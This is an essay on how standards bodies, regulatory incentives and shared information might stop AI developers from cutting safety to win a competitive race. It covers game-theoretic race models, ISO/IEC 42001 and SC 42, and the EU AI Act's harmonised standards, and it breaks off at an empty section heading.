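# Standards Bodies, Regulatory Sandboxes and Shared Learning as Defences Against a Race to the Bottom in AI Safety

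## How competition can wear down safety rules

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers its safety or ethical standards because its rivals do or might, and all of them end up worse off than if none had. The phrase goes back to American company law, where the legal scholar William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by loosening the duties its law placed on their managers. In artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is that companies will cut back on safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or delaying a release until its developer understands the risks. This work takes money and time, and a company that spends less of both may reach the market first.

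Competition occurs at two levels. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. Countries and states compete to attract those developers, and lighter rules are one thing they can offer. This second kind is called regulatory competition, and it can raise standards as well as lower them. The two levels are connected. Writing from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a country that regulates alone may start a contest between regulators instead of making development more careful.

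Governments, standards bodies and the companies themselves have proposed or tried institutions to keep companies from cutting safety to compete. A small example helps show what such an institution has to do.

### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose between careful and fast development. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

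| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

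If a regulator detects fast developers with probability p and fines them an amount F, going fast costs them p × F on average. Going fast was worth 1 more than being careful in either column, so being careful becomes the better choice once p × F exceeds 1. A regulator that detects one fast developer in four (p = 0.25) needs a fine above 4, which is the entire payoff of a lone fast developer. A regulator that detects half of them needs a fine above 2.

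The fine also has to apply to both companies. If A falls under the regulator and B operates from another country, A becomes careful and earns 1, while B stays fast and earns 4. A then has a strong reason to lobby against the fine or to move, and its government has a reason to listen.

Developers can also be led to choose caution without fines. Suppose the payoff for being the only fast developer falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because large customers refuse to buy from a company that skipped its tests. If B is careful, A now earns 3 by being careful and 2.5 by going fast, so once both are careful neither wants to change. Both going fast is also still stable, since a careful A facing a fast B earns only 1 rather than 2. Let q be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful then earns A 1 + 2q on average and going fast earns 2 + 0.5q, so being careful is better once q exceeds two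 thirds. Trustworthy information about B can be enough to raise q above that level. In the original game the same information would not have changed A's choice, because going fast was better by 1 at every value of q. Small fines also become more useful. An average fine of 0.25, too small to change A's choice in the original game, lowers the required q from two thirds to one half.

Askell and colleagues generalise the example into five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. One is trust, the q of the example. The other four concern payoffs: companies gain a lot when all are cautious, lose little when they are cautious and others are not, gain little from exploiting a careful rival, and lose a lot when everyone cuts corners. They also ask why companies in other industries where speed is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They think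 the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together made companies bear more of the cost of their own failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept.

The paper argues that pressure from buyers, liability and regulators to make products safe is weaker in AI. Buyers can seldom tell how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. Regulators also have trouble measuring the risk. The paper acknowledges that its payoff table leaves out some complications. Caution comes in degrees, a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and parties to a vague agreement may disagree about whether anyone has broken it. Preventing such disputes is a large part of the case for written technical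 standards.

### How close the rivals are

The example treats the developers as equally able. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, drops that assumption and lets precaution vary by degree. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The larger µ is,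 the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε/n that it causes a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), which falls to zero once µ reaches en. More teams or more enmity make disaster more likely.

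When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams take the risks. The probability of disaster is

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) for µ below en − e + 1,

and (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) above it.

When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) while µ is below e, with a further term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ), to add above that. Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster:

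| Teams, enmity, weight of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| n = 5, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 2, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that learns it is weak can do little to compete except cut its safety margin, and a leader that sees a rival just behind gives up its own margin to stay ahead. The last row shows their qualification that, when enmity is low and skill carries little weight, making everything public is less dangerous than letting each team know only its own skill. Enmity also has a large effect of its own. With five teams that know nothing and µ = 2, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

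This is consistent with the two-developer example, where information restored cooperation, because the two cases involve different kinds of information. A gained by learning whether B was being careful, whereas the teams in the race model learn how strong their rivals are. A scheme for sharing test results could easily disclose both at once.

The finding about capabilities is also less general than it looks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that the highest score always wins in the earlier model. They add luck by varying how decisive a small lead is, and find that public information then carries less risk than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when public information reveals a wide gap between them, and this effect outweighs the danger when it reveals that they are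 level. One of their illustrations is the Manhattan Project, where Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged delay. They attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Whether frontier AI is a decisive race in this sense is an empirical question that neither model can answer.

### Where regulating a race helps and where it harms

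In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study when a rule-maker should step in at all, using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies are doing well. Safe developers spend extra on safety and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip that expense and move at speed s > 1, but lose everything with probability p_r. When the final prize is close and large, developers as a group do better being safe if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, since two unsafe rivals reach the prize s times faster but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Imitation leads them to safety only if p_r is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize.

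At a speed of 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that developers choose caution on their own, so regulation changes nothing. Below 0.33, fast development benefits the group as well as the developer, so a rule against it destroys value. Regulating unsafe behaviour helps only between the two thresholds, where private and collective interests conflict. This range widens as the number of competitors grows. When the prize is far off, developers tend to be more careful than is best for the group, and under the model it is better to encourage risk.

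I would not carry these thresholds into policy, and the model's own terms show why.

In the model, welfare means the developers' average payoff. The zones remain when rivals share the damage from a disaster, but the average leaves out people outside the race. Counting their losses would reduce the lower threshold and widen the range in which rules help. Nobody can accurately measure the model's central quantity, the probability of disaster, in advance.

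*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, proposes a way around that ignorance. In its model, developers may promise one another to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if all parties agree. Those who decline can take risks freely. Those who promise and then cheat are slowed by a penalty that either the partner or an outside institution imposes. This arrangement gives good outcomes in all three zones of the short race, whereas punishing every risk-taker does harm where the risk is low. The result depends on the penalty and on somebody noticing the breach, so the model does not describe voluntary pledges that lack either.

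### Reasons to doubt the race

All of these models assume that being first is worth a lot, but Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where they do, developers have less reason to trade safety for speed.

Fear of a common disaster can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each continuously chooses how fast to advance its capability, while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, restraint is the only stable outcome, even without government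 intervention. In between, either can happen. If firms can hide their internal models for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives less reason to expect openness to help. In its model, stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With a middling amount, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first. The paper quotes Amodei, who said at Davos in January 2026 that he would prefer a mutual slowdown but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

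Other theorists reach the opposite conclusion about catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner's advantage is so large that players deploy early however great the shared loss would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that advocates of racing overrate the prize and overlook how far one side's racing provokes the other's. The disagreement depends on how much the winner gains, how soon rivals can respond and whether they believe the disaster could happen. None of these papers measures those things in the actual industry.

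Strict rules in one jurisdiction can spread to others instead of being worn down by competition. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after that state's limits on car emissions, which were stricter than the national ones. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, other states adopted its limits, and national rules later moved towards them. In Europe, German manufacturers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter limits at home. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the European Union has a similar "Brussels effect", because companies that must meet EU rules to reach its consumers often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

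Upward pressure on safety rules needs a large market, a rule that applies to whatever enters it, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. This makes it plausible for a rule about the model that a company sells in Europe, but weak for a rule about how the company trains or tests models in another country. The pressure also weakens if a developer can offer Europeans a separate version or release there later, which may be possible.

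Anthropic has made a related claim that AI developers can have a "race to the top", in which one adopts a stricter policy and rivals follow so as not to lose customers, staff or standing with regulators. This is the two-developer example with a lower reward for going fast alone, and it works only while that reward stays low. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its own pledge to pause development, which is a reason for caution about how long the reward will stay low.

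### The tools, and five points for comparing them

The institutions proposed or tried fall roughly into three families. The first is standards, which are documents agreed in a recognised body that set requirements or methods. Their use is voluntary unless a law or contract demands it. Peter Cihon's 2019 proposal to coordinate AI development through international standards is one example, and companies' own published safety policies do a similar job less formally. The second is policy experiments. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests an innovation under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, while a regulatory waiver gives conditional, temporary relief from a rule or its penalties. The third is shared learning, in which companies or governments pool what they find out about risks, tests or accidents. Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the United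 Nations nuclear agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Outside verifiers and self-regulatory bodies do not belong to a single family, since they mostly check compliance with existing rules and penalise breaches.

Whether any of these alters the choices in the example comes down to five points:

- Who is bound. A rule that reaches A and misses B can hand B the market.
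- What is required. "Careful" has to mean something definite enough for a breach to be recognisable.
- Who checks. The probability of detection, p, depends on the checker's access, skill and independence.
- What a breach costs. F may be a fine, a lost contract, exclusion from a market or a damaged reputation, and what counts is its size multiplied by p.
- What changed in behaviour. This is the hardest to establish, because a company that signs a pledge or obtains a certificate may have been doing the same things beforehand.

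## ISO/IEC 42001 and the international standards bodies

Standards bodies write the descriptions of careful development that people need to tell a careful developer from a fast one. The two with the widest reach are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work, published in December 2023.

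### How the committees write a standard

ISO and IEC formed a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, in 1987, and JTC 1 created Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) for AI in 2017. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as SC 42's secretariat. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size.

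A standard starts as a proposal from a member. Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda, so a subject that no member proposes gets no standard. If the members accept the proposal, a working group of experts drafts the text and the members comment on successive versions. National bodies then vote on the draft, which needs two thirds of the participating members' votes and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO aims for consensus, meaning that no important party sustains its opposition on a substantial point. This does not require unanimity, and small changes are often enough to achieve it, according to Cihon (2019) in *Standards for AI Governance*.

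Developing a standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, and committees typically revise it every five years. ISO and IEC have quicker routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still slow for AI, and warn that their lighter scrutiny gives companies more chance to get their own text adopted. ISO and IEC fund their work partly by selling standards, so anyone who wants to know what a company has agreed to may have to buy the document.

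The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), best known for its Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards, opens most of its AI working groups to interested individuals rather than national delegations. That makes it easier for a researcher to take part, but Fort notes that the participants are disproportionately American.

### Why companies follow voluntary documents

Cihon distinguishes network standards from enforced standards. Companies adopt network standards without being forced to, because they gain by using the same standard as everybody else, as phone makers do with Wi-Fi. Enforced standards, such as pollution standards, need somebody outside the industry to reward compliance or punish noncompliance. Each factory does better by ignoring a pollution standard while the others comply, as in the prisoner's dilemma between the two developers. Most AI safety standards also need this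 outside enforcement.

Governments can supply that pressure by writing a voluntary standard into law, as Australia did for internet-connected consumer devices. Since 4 March 2026, manufacturers and suppliers of these devices have had to meet security requirements that draw on a European standard, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). Governments can also require standards when they buy goods and services. Managers at the US Department of Defense can cite an international software standard in a request for proposals, include it in the contract and judge the contractor's work by it. Large companies make similar demands of suppliers. A company that follows a standard may also pay less for insurance and be better able to defend itself in court after an accident.

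Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard where one exists and would be effective and appropriate. A government that writes a different rule can face a complaint from its trading partners, which in principle limits how far national rules can diverge.

The agreement has large gaps, however. It does not require any government to regulate, and it allows departures for urgent problems of safety or national security. It covers products and the processes connected with them, which in Cihon's reading excludes fundamental AI research, and lawyers disagree over whether it covers purely digital goods at all. Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 of some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 formal concerns and 6 disputes, which suggest that governments seldom litigate.

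Purchasing pressure may also be weaker in AI than in industries where a few dominant buyers can insist that every supplier has a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi point out that general-purpose models sell across all sectors, so no single group of buyers has that power, and there are few sellers.

### Cihon's argument, and what followed

Cihon, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, worried that countries competing for AI companies would loosen their rules. He proposed international standards as a way to build trust among states and laboratories. Standards committees give rivals a place to settle technical disagreements. Early agreement on definitions and measurements can also lead to firmer commitments, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol. A laboratory that publicly commits to a specific standard also reveals something about its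 practices without publishing its research.

This last idea fits the race models in the previous section better than a call for general openness would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risk once they learn how strong their rivals are. A safety standard could show how careful a rival is without revealing its capability.

Cihon acknowledged that people have less reason to reward compliance the further a practice is from a sale, so he expected no safety standard for basic research unless the AI community made a deliberate effort. In 2019 the leading laboratories that shared his concerns were missing from the committees. Years later, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees still described OpenAI as largely absent. They suggested that because AI products work without common standards, a company with no tradition of standards work has little incentive to learn it. This has started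 to change. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from June 2026, lists SC 42 among the bodies in which the company takes part.

The claim about trust has less support. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of which organisations follow which standards, and their interviewees said adoption of international AI standards was generally low. A laboratory cannot gain confidence in its rivals from commitments it cannot see. Competing documents from industry groups and government institutes make this worse, since a company can choose the one that suits it. Interviewees said the number of options was overwhelming.

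Cihon also judged SC 42 a better place to focus effort than IEEE, because governments had written ISO standards into regulation and he could find no such case for IEEE. That judgement looks sound, since the European bodies that write standards for the EU's AI Act have adopted some ISO/IEC texts, though they found others inadequate.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it applies to how an organisation runs its AI work and not to any particular model. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a compliance page from the software company Genesys, describes the standard as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving a management system.

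An organisation implements ISO/IEC 42001 in roughly the steps given in HackerNoon's *Why ISO Standards Are the Foundation of Responsible AI Governance*. It works out who its AI affects and which laws apply, decides which of its activities the management system will cover, and gets its leaders to adopt a policy with named responsibilities. It assesses the risks, and separately the effects its AI could have on individuals and society. It then goes through an annex of 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and information for users, and records which it applies and why it leaves any out. After that it carries out internal audits and management reviews, and must correct any failures this reveals.

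ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the hardest choices to the company, including what level of risk is acceptable. It contains no list of dangerous capabilities, no prescribed test and no point at which a release must stop. If a developer found that its new model gave useful help with making a biological weapon, the standard would require a procedure for assessing that risk, somebody responsible for the decision and a record of it. An auditor could object if any of these were missing. But if the developer met these requirements, accepted the risk under its own criteria and released the model, the auditor would have little basis in the standard to object.

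Certification adds an outside check. The company hires an auditing firm (a certification body), and a national accreditation body vouches for that firm. For example, the Dutch accreditation council recognised the British firm BSI for this work in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). According to AI CERTs, which sells training and so has a commercial interest in the subject, the audit has two stages, a certificate typically lasts three years and auditors return each year. A company that fails loses the certificate, and perhaps a contract that depended on it, but is not fined.

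AI CERTs lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the certified companies, and Roberts and Ziosi also name Anthropic as an early user of the standard. This is a respectable share of the major AI companies. But each certificate covers only the activities the company put in scope, so one for a cloud service is weak evidence of how the parent company trains its most capable model. Roberts and Ziosi describe even this uptake as unusual for an international AI standard.

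### What ISO 14001 did to pollution

It is too early to measure the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on AI companies, but its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, dates from 1996 and works the same way. A company sets its own environmental objectives within a required management process, and an outside auditor certifies the process. The standard sets no limits on emissions. Cihon counts more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, at a total cost that can exceed $100,000 per facility. He takes this as proof that companies will spend substantial sums on a voluntary standard, and he credits ISO 14001 with spreading better practice to average firms that do not market themselves as green. He also accepts that it has not solved the larger environmental problems.

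It is harder to establish whether certification reduces pollution, because plants that are already clean may be the ones that apply. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash tried to account for this in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), a study of more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They modelled the decision to certify together with its consequences, and found that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of the law. The result is encouraging, but the management system helped these facilities comply with legal limits that government inspectors already enforced. Most frontier AI safety work has had no such rules.

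*Racing to the Bottom? Trade, Environmental Governance, and ISO 14001* (2006), by the same two authors, examined the race to the bottom directly, using data on 108 countries over seven years. It found that trade encouraged adoption of ISO 14001 where a country's main export markets had adopted it. In this case, competition for foreign customers spread the stricter practice.

Studies from inside certified organisations are less favourable. Olivier Boiral, in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), examined nine of them and found that adoption was often ceremonial, with documents that satisfied outsiders but had little connection to daily work. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities and found better environmental performance among those that had implemented the standard thoroughly. Customers could not have used the certificate to identify these facilities,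 because all of them held the same one.

In the version of the two-developer example where caution can sustain itself, A had to be more than two thirds sure that B was careful. If A starts at one half, and every careful developer gets a certificate along with a share x of the fast ones, then seeing B's certificate raises A's probability that B is careful to 1/(1 + x). This exceeds two thirds only if x is below one half. If any developer willing to pay for the paperwork can pass, x is close to 1 and A learns almost nothing from the certificate.

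### Standards for frontier models

Much of SC 42's published work is general. It has standards on terminology and risk management and a 2024 report on functional safety, the discipline of keeping the risk of equipment failures tolerable. In 2025 it was still drafting an amendment to add generative AI to its terminology standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is also developing requirements for functional safety in AI systems, a project registered since May 2024 (Genorma, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*).

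Newer proposals are more relevant to frontier AI. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts considered it at SC 42's meeting in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), though such a text usually needs several years of review and ballots. If it is adopted, results from different companies will be easier to compare, which is necessary for recognising a breach.

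Another proposal, ISO/IEC 26200, would cover the evaluation and governance of large language models, but it excludes proprietary models and therefore most frontier models. Voting on it closed on 9 December 2025. In late January 2026, the Institute for Standardization of Serbia listed it as a preliminary item, which appears to be a step back.

Outside SC 42, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a cybersecurity standard for AI in January 2026, with 13 principles covering AI systems from design to retirement. It protects these systems from attacks such as data poisoning, whereas frontier safety is largely about protecting people from what the systems can do.

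An American project addresses this most directly. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants in June to help develop a new framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a US body despite its name, is running the project with support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to the US standards agency NIST, had already argued that a general testing standard would suit tests for dangerous capabilities badly, because they involve far more elaborate threat modelling than other AI tests. This is a reasonable technical point, but the Forum's support means that the companies with most to lose from a demanding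 standard are helping to launch this one.

Other institutions have moved in the same direction without writing binding text. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international frontier standards, with common measurements and incident reporting. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute hopes that agreed practice can later inform formal standards but does not seek to impose requirements.

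Fort suggests deciding which subjects to standardise first by how directly a standard would improve frontier safety and whether the science is mature enough to support one. In its plan, NIST lists shared testing practices, the labelling of digital content by origin, and incident response among the subjects that are ready, but holds that methods for explaining a model's inner workings need more research first. Fort adds independent scrutiny by outside experts, protocols for deployment, and monitoring for new information about what a model can do.

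Fort would also match the subject to the countries taking part. One group in her scheme is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 joint statement on AI safety by ten mostly Western-aligned countries and the European Union.

| Countries taking part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
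| United States and China, possibly with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The scheme assigns safety thresholds to the group that excludes China, so the standard that most directly limits fast development would not cover one of the main competitors.

### Slow committees, and the people on them

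It is hard for a 36-month project to keep up with models that change several times a year. Roberts and Ziosi think ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, on which experts already agree, and leave "leading-edge" ones, such as new evaluation methods, to industry groups and government institutes that can publish quickly. The ISO standard would then describe the process, and the faster bodies would supply the tests it calls for.

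This division of labour is sensible and would make better use of each body. It would do less to slow a race, because developers are most tempted to cut corners on the newest risks, for which tests are least settled. Those risks would remain with bodies that have no certification system and fewer ties to law.

Another complaint is that companies have too much influence. One interviewee said that Big Tech pays some people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Multinationals can also place staff on several national committees at once, which weakens the protection that one vote per country should give. Small firms and poorer countries are underrepresented too, and another participant estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures.

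Cihon defends the committees on the grounds that proposals must win on technical argument, which gives a single knowledgeable researcher unusual influence. He concedes that technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, each benefiting different parties. Roberts and Ziosi suggest continued grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, better training, and wider use of NIST's "zero drafts", early texts that outsiders can comment on. Some civil society participants doubted that anything short of full membership would help. Wider participation can also slow the work further, because newcomers reopen points the committee had nearly agreed on.

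### China, the United States and Europe

China has invested heavily in the international committees. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the country's market regulator said in November 2026 that China had led work on 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports from the same press conference that nearly 400 Chinese experts have registered for ISO and IEC work on AI. Of these, 155 are in SC 42, where they sit in every working group. The regulator's total counts standards whose development China has led, not necessarily published ones, and it includes a proposed guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes.

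Governments may use the committees to give their own companies an advantage. Cihon noted in 2019 that Chinese national standards in related fields, such as cloud computing, differed from international ones in ways that observers thought favoured domestic industry. Every large country has a motive to bring international standards close to its own.

But a country that wants its text adopted has to persuade the others. At the November press conference, Chinese officials said that the European Union had adopted a China-led standard on data quality for machine learning, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*). American and Chinese delegations both attended SC 42's Singapore meeting. So rivalry has not stopped the two countries from taking part in the committee, though data quality is a much easier subject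 than a limit on dangerous capabilities, where both sides would have to give something up to agree.

### Fairness, and other things people disagree about

Fairness in AI systems is harder to standardise than the width of a shipping container because it is a moral and legal question that countries answer differently. Under a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a selection rate for one group that is below four fifths of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. If an employer interviews 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

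Committees have mostly standardised procedures. IEEE began its 7000 series in 2016 to deal with ethical issues in autonomous systems. Under IEEE 7000-2021, designers ask the people a system will affect what they value and turn the answers into design requirements. IEEE 7003-2024 offers processes for dealing with bias. An ISO/IEC technical report from 2021 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Cihon thought that an IEEE certification scheme for transparency, accountability and bias could fail if nobody outside the companies verified the results.

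Some interviewees defended this approach by arguing that a standards body should not choose between moral positions and can still give useful technical guidance. But two companies can follow the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either being in breach. Large language models make this harder because they produce text, and people agree less about what a fair distribution of text would be than about what a fair share of job interviews would be.

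Frontier safety thresholds raise the same problem. It is partly a question of values how much added risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for a more useful model, so Fort assigns those thresholds to countries that already have similar appetites for risk.

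## The European Union's technical standards for high-risk AI

Companies adopt ISO/IEC 42001 voluntarily, and a company that abandons it risks little more than losing a contract. The European Union has tried to give technical standards more force by tying some of them to a law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and sell them under their own names.

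A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk. The duties apply to anyone who sells these systems in the EU, wherever they are based. They do not cover the training of frontier models, for which the EU has separate rules and a code of practice, but a frontier developer that sold its own hiring tool would have the same duties as any other provider.

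The Act contains little technical detail. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure. The EU relies on standards for that detail.

### From a request to a legal presumption

A standard reaches legal force in five steps, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its longer account to the EU's Ombudsman:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the recognised European standards organisations and names the legal requirements the standards should cover. For high-risk AI it asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Like ISO and IEC, both are private organisations of national standards bodies.
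2. A committee drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC created Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021, and experts join it through their national bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law but do not draft or vote.
3. The national bodies open the finished draft to a public enquiry, in which anybody can comment, and then hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission assesses the adopted standard, in this case with its own AI specialists instead of outside consultants. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
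5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the Act, once a harmonised standard is published, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an authority doubts its accuracy. If the company followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, the authority has to show that the software breaks the law anyway. If the company used its own method, it has to persuade the authority that the method was good enough. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so most companies will probably prefer the standard.

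Manufacturers of regulated products have a further reason to use harmonised standards. Some product laws let manufacturers that apply them assess their own products. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. For most Annex III uses, providers assess their own systems in any case, and only biometric systems may need an outside body.

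Because of the presumption of conformity, the quality of a harmonised standard matters more than the quality of ISO/IEC 42001. A precise standard helps an authority recognise a breach, which raises p, the probability of detection in the two-developer example. A lax standard lowers p, because a careless provider can cite it as a defence. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference, but they can do so only after publication.

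### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", which are technical requirements that it writes itself and that carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It may do so if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or produce standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no reason to expect a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. A provider that does not follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

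If the Commission could not adopt common specifications, a committee that never finished its standards could stop the law from working as planned. The Commission has not used this power. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it wrote that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but was not planning common specifications. It wanted to keep the committee's expertise and consensus, and thought it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

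There is a practical case for the Commission's choice not to write its own specifications. Reviewing all the drafts in February 2025 occupied about a dozen officials, and writing ten sets of specifications would take far more. But the Commission also gave up its main means of putting pressure on JTC 21, which had less reason to hurry once it knew that nobody else was preparing a text.

### Three and a half years to the first standard

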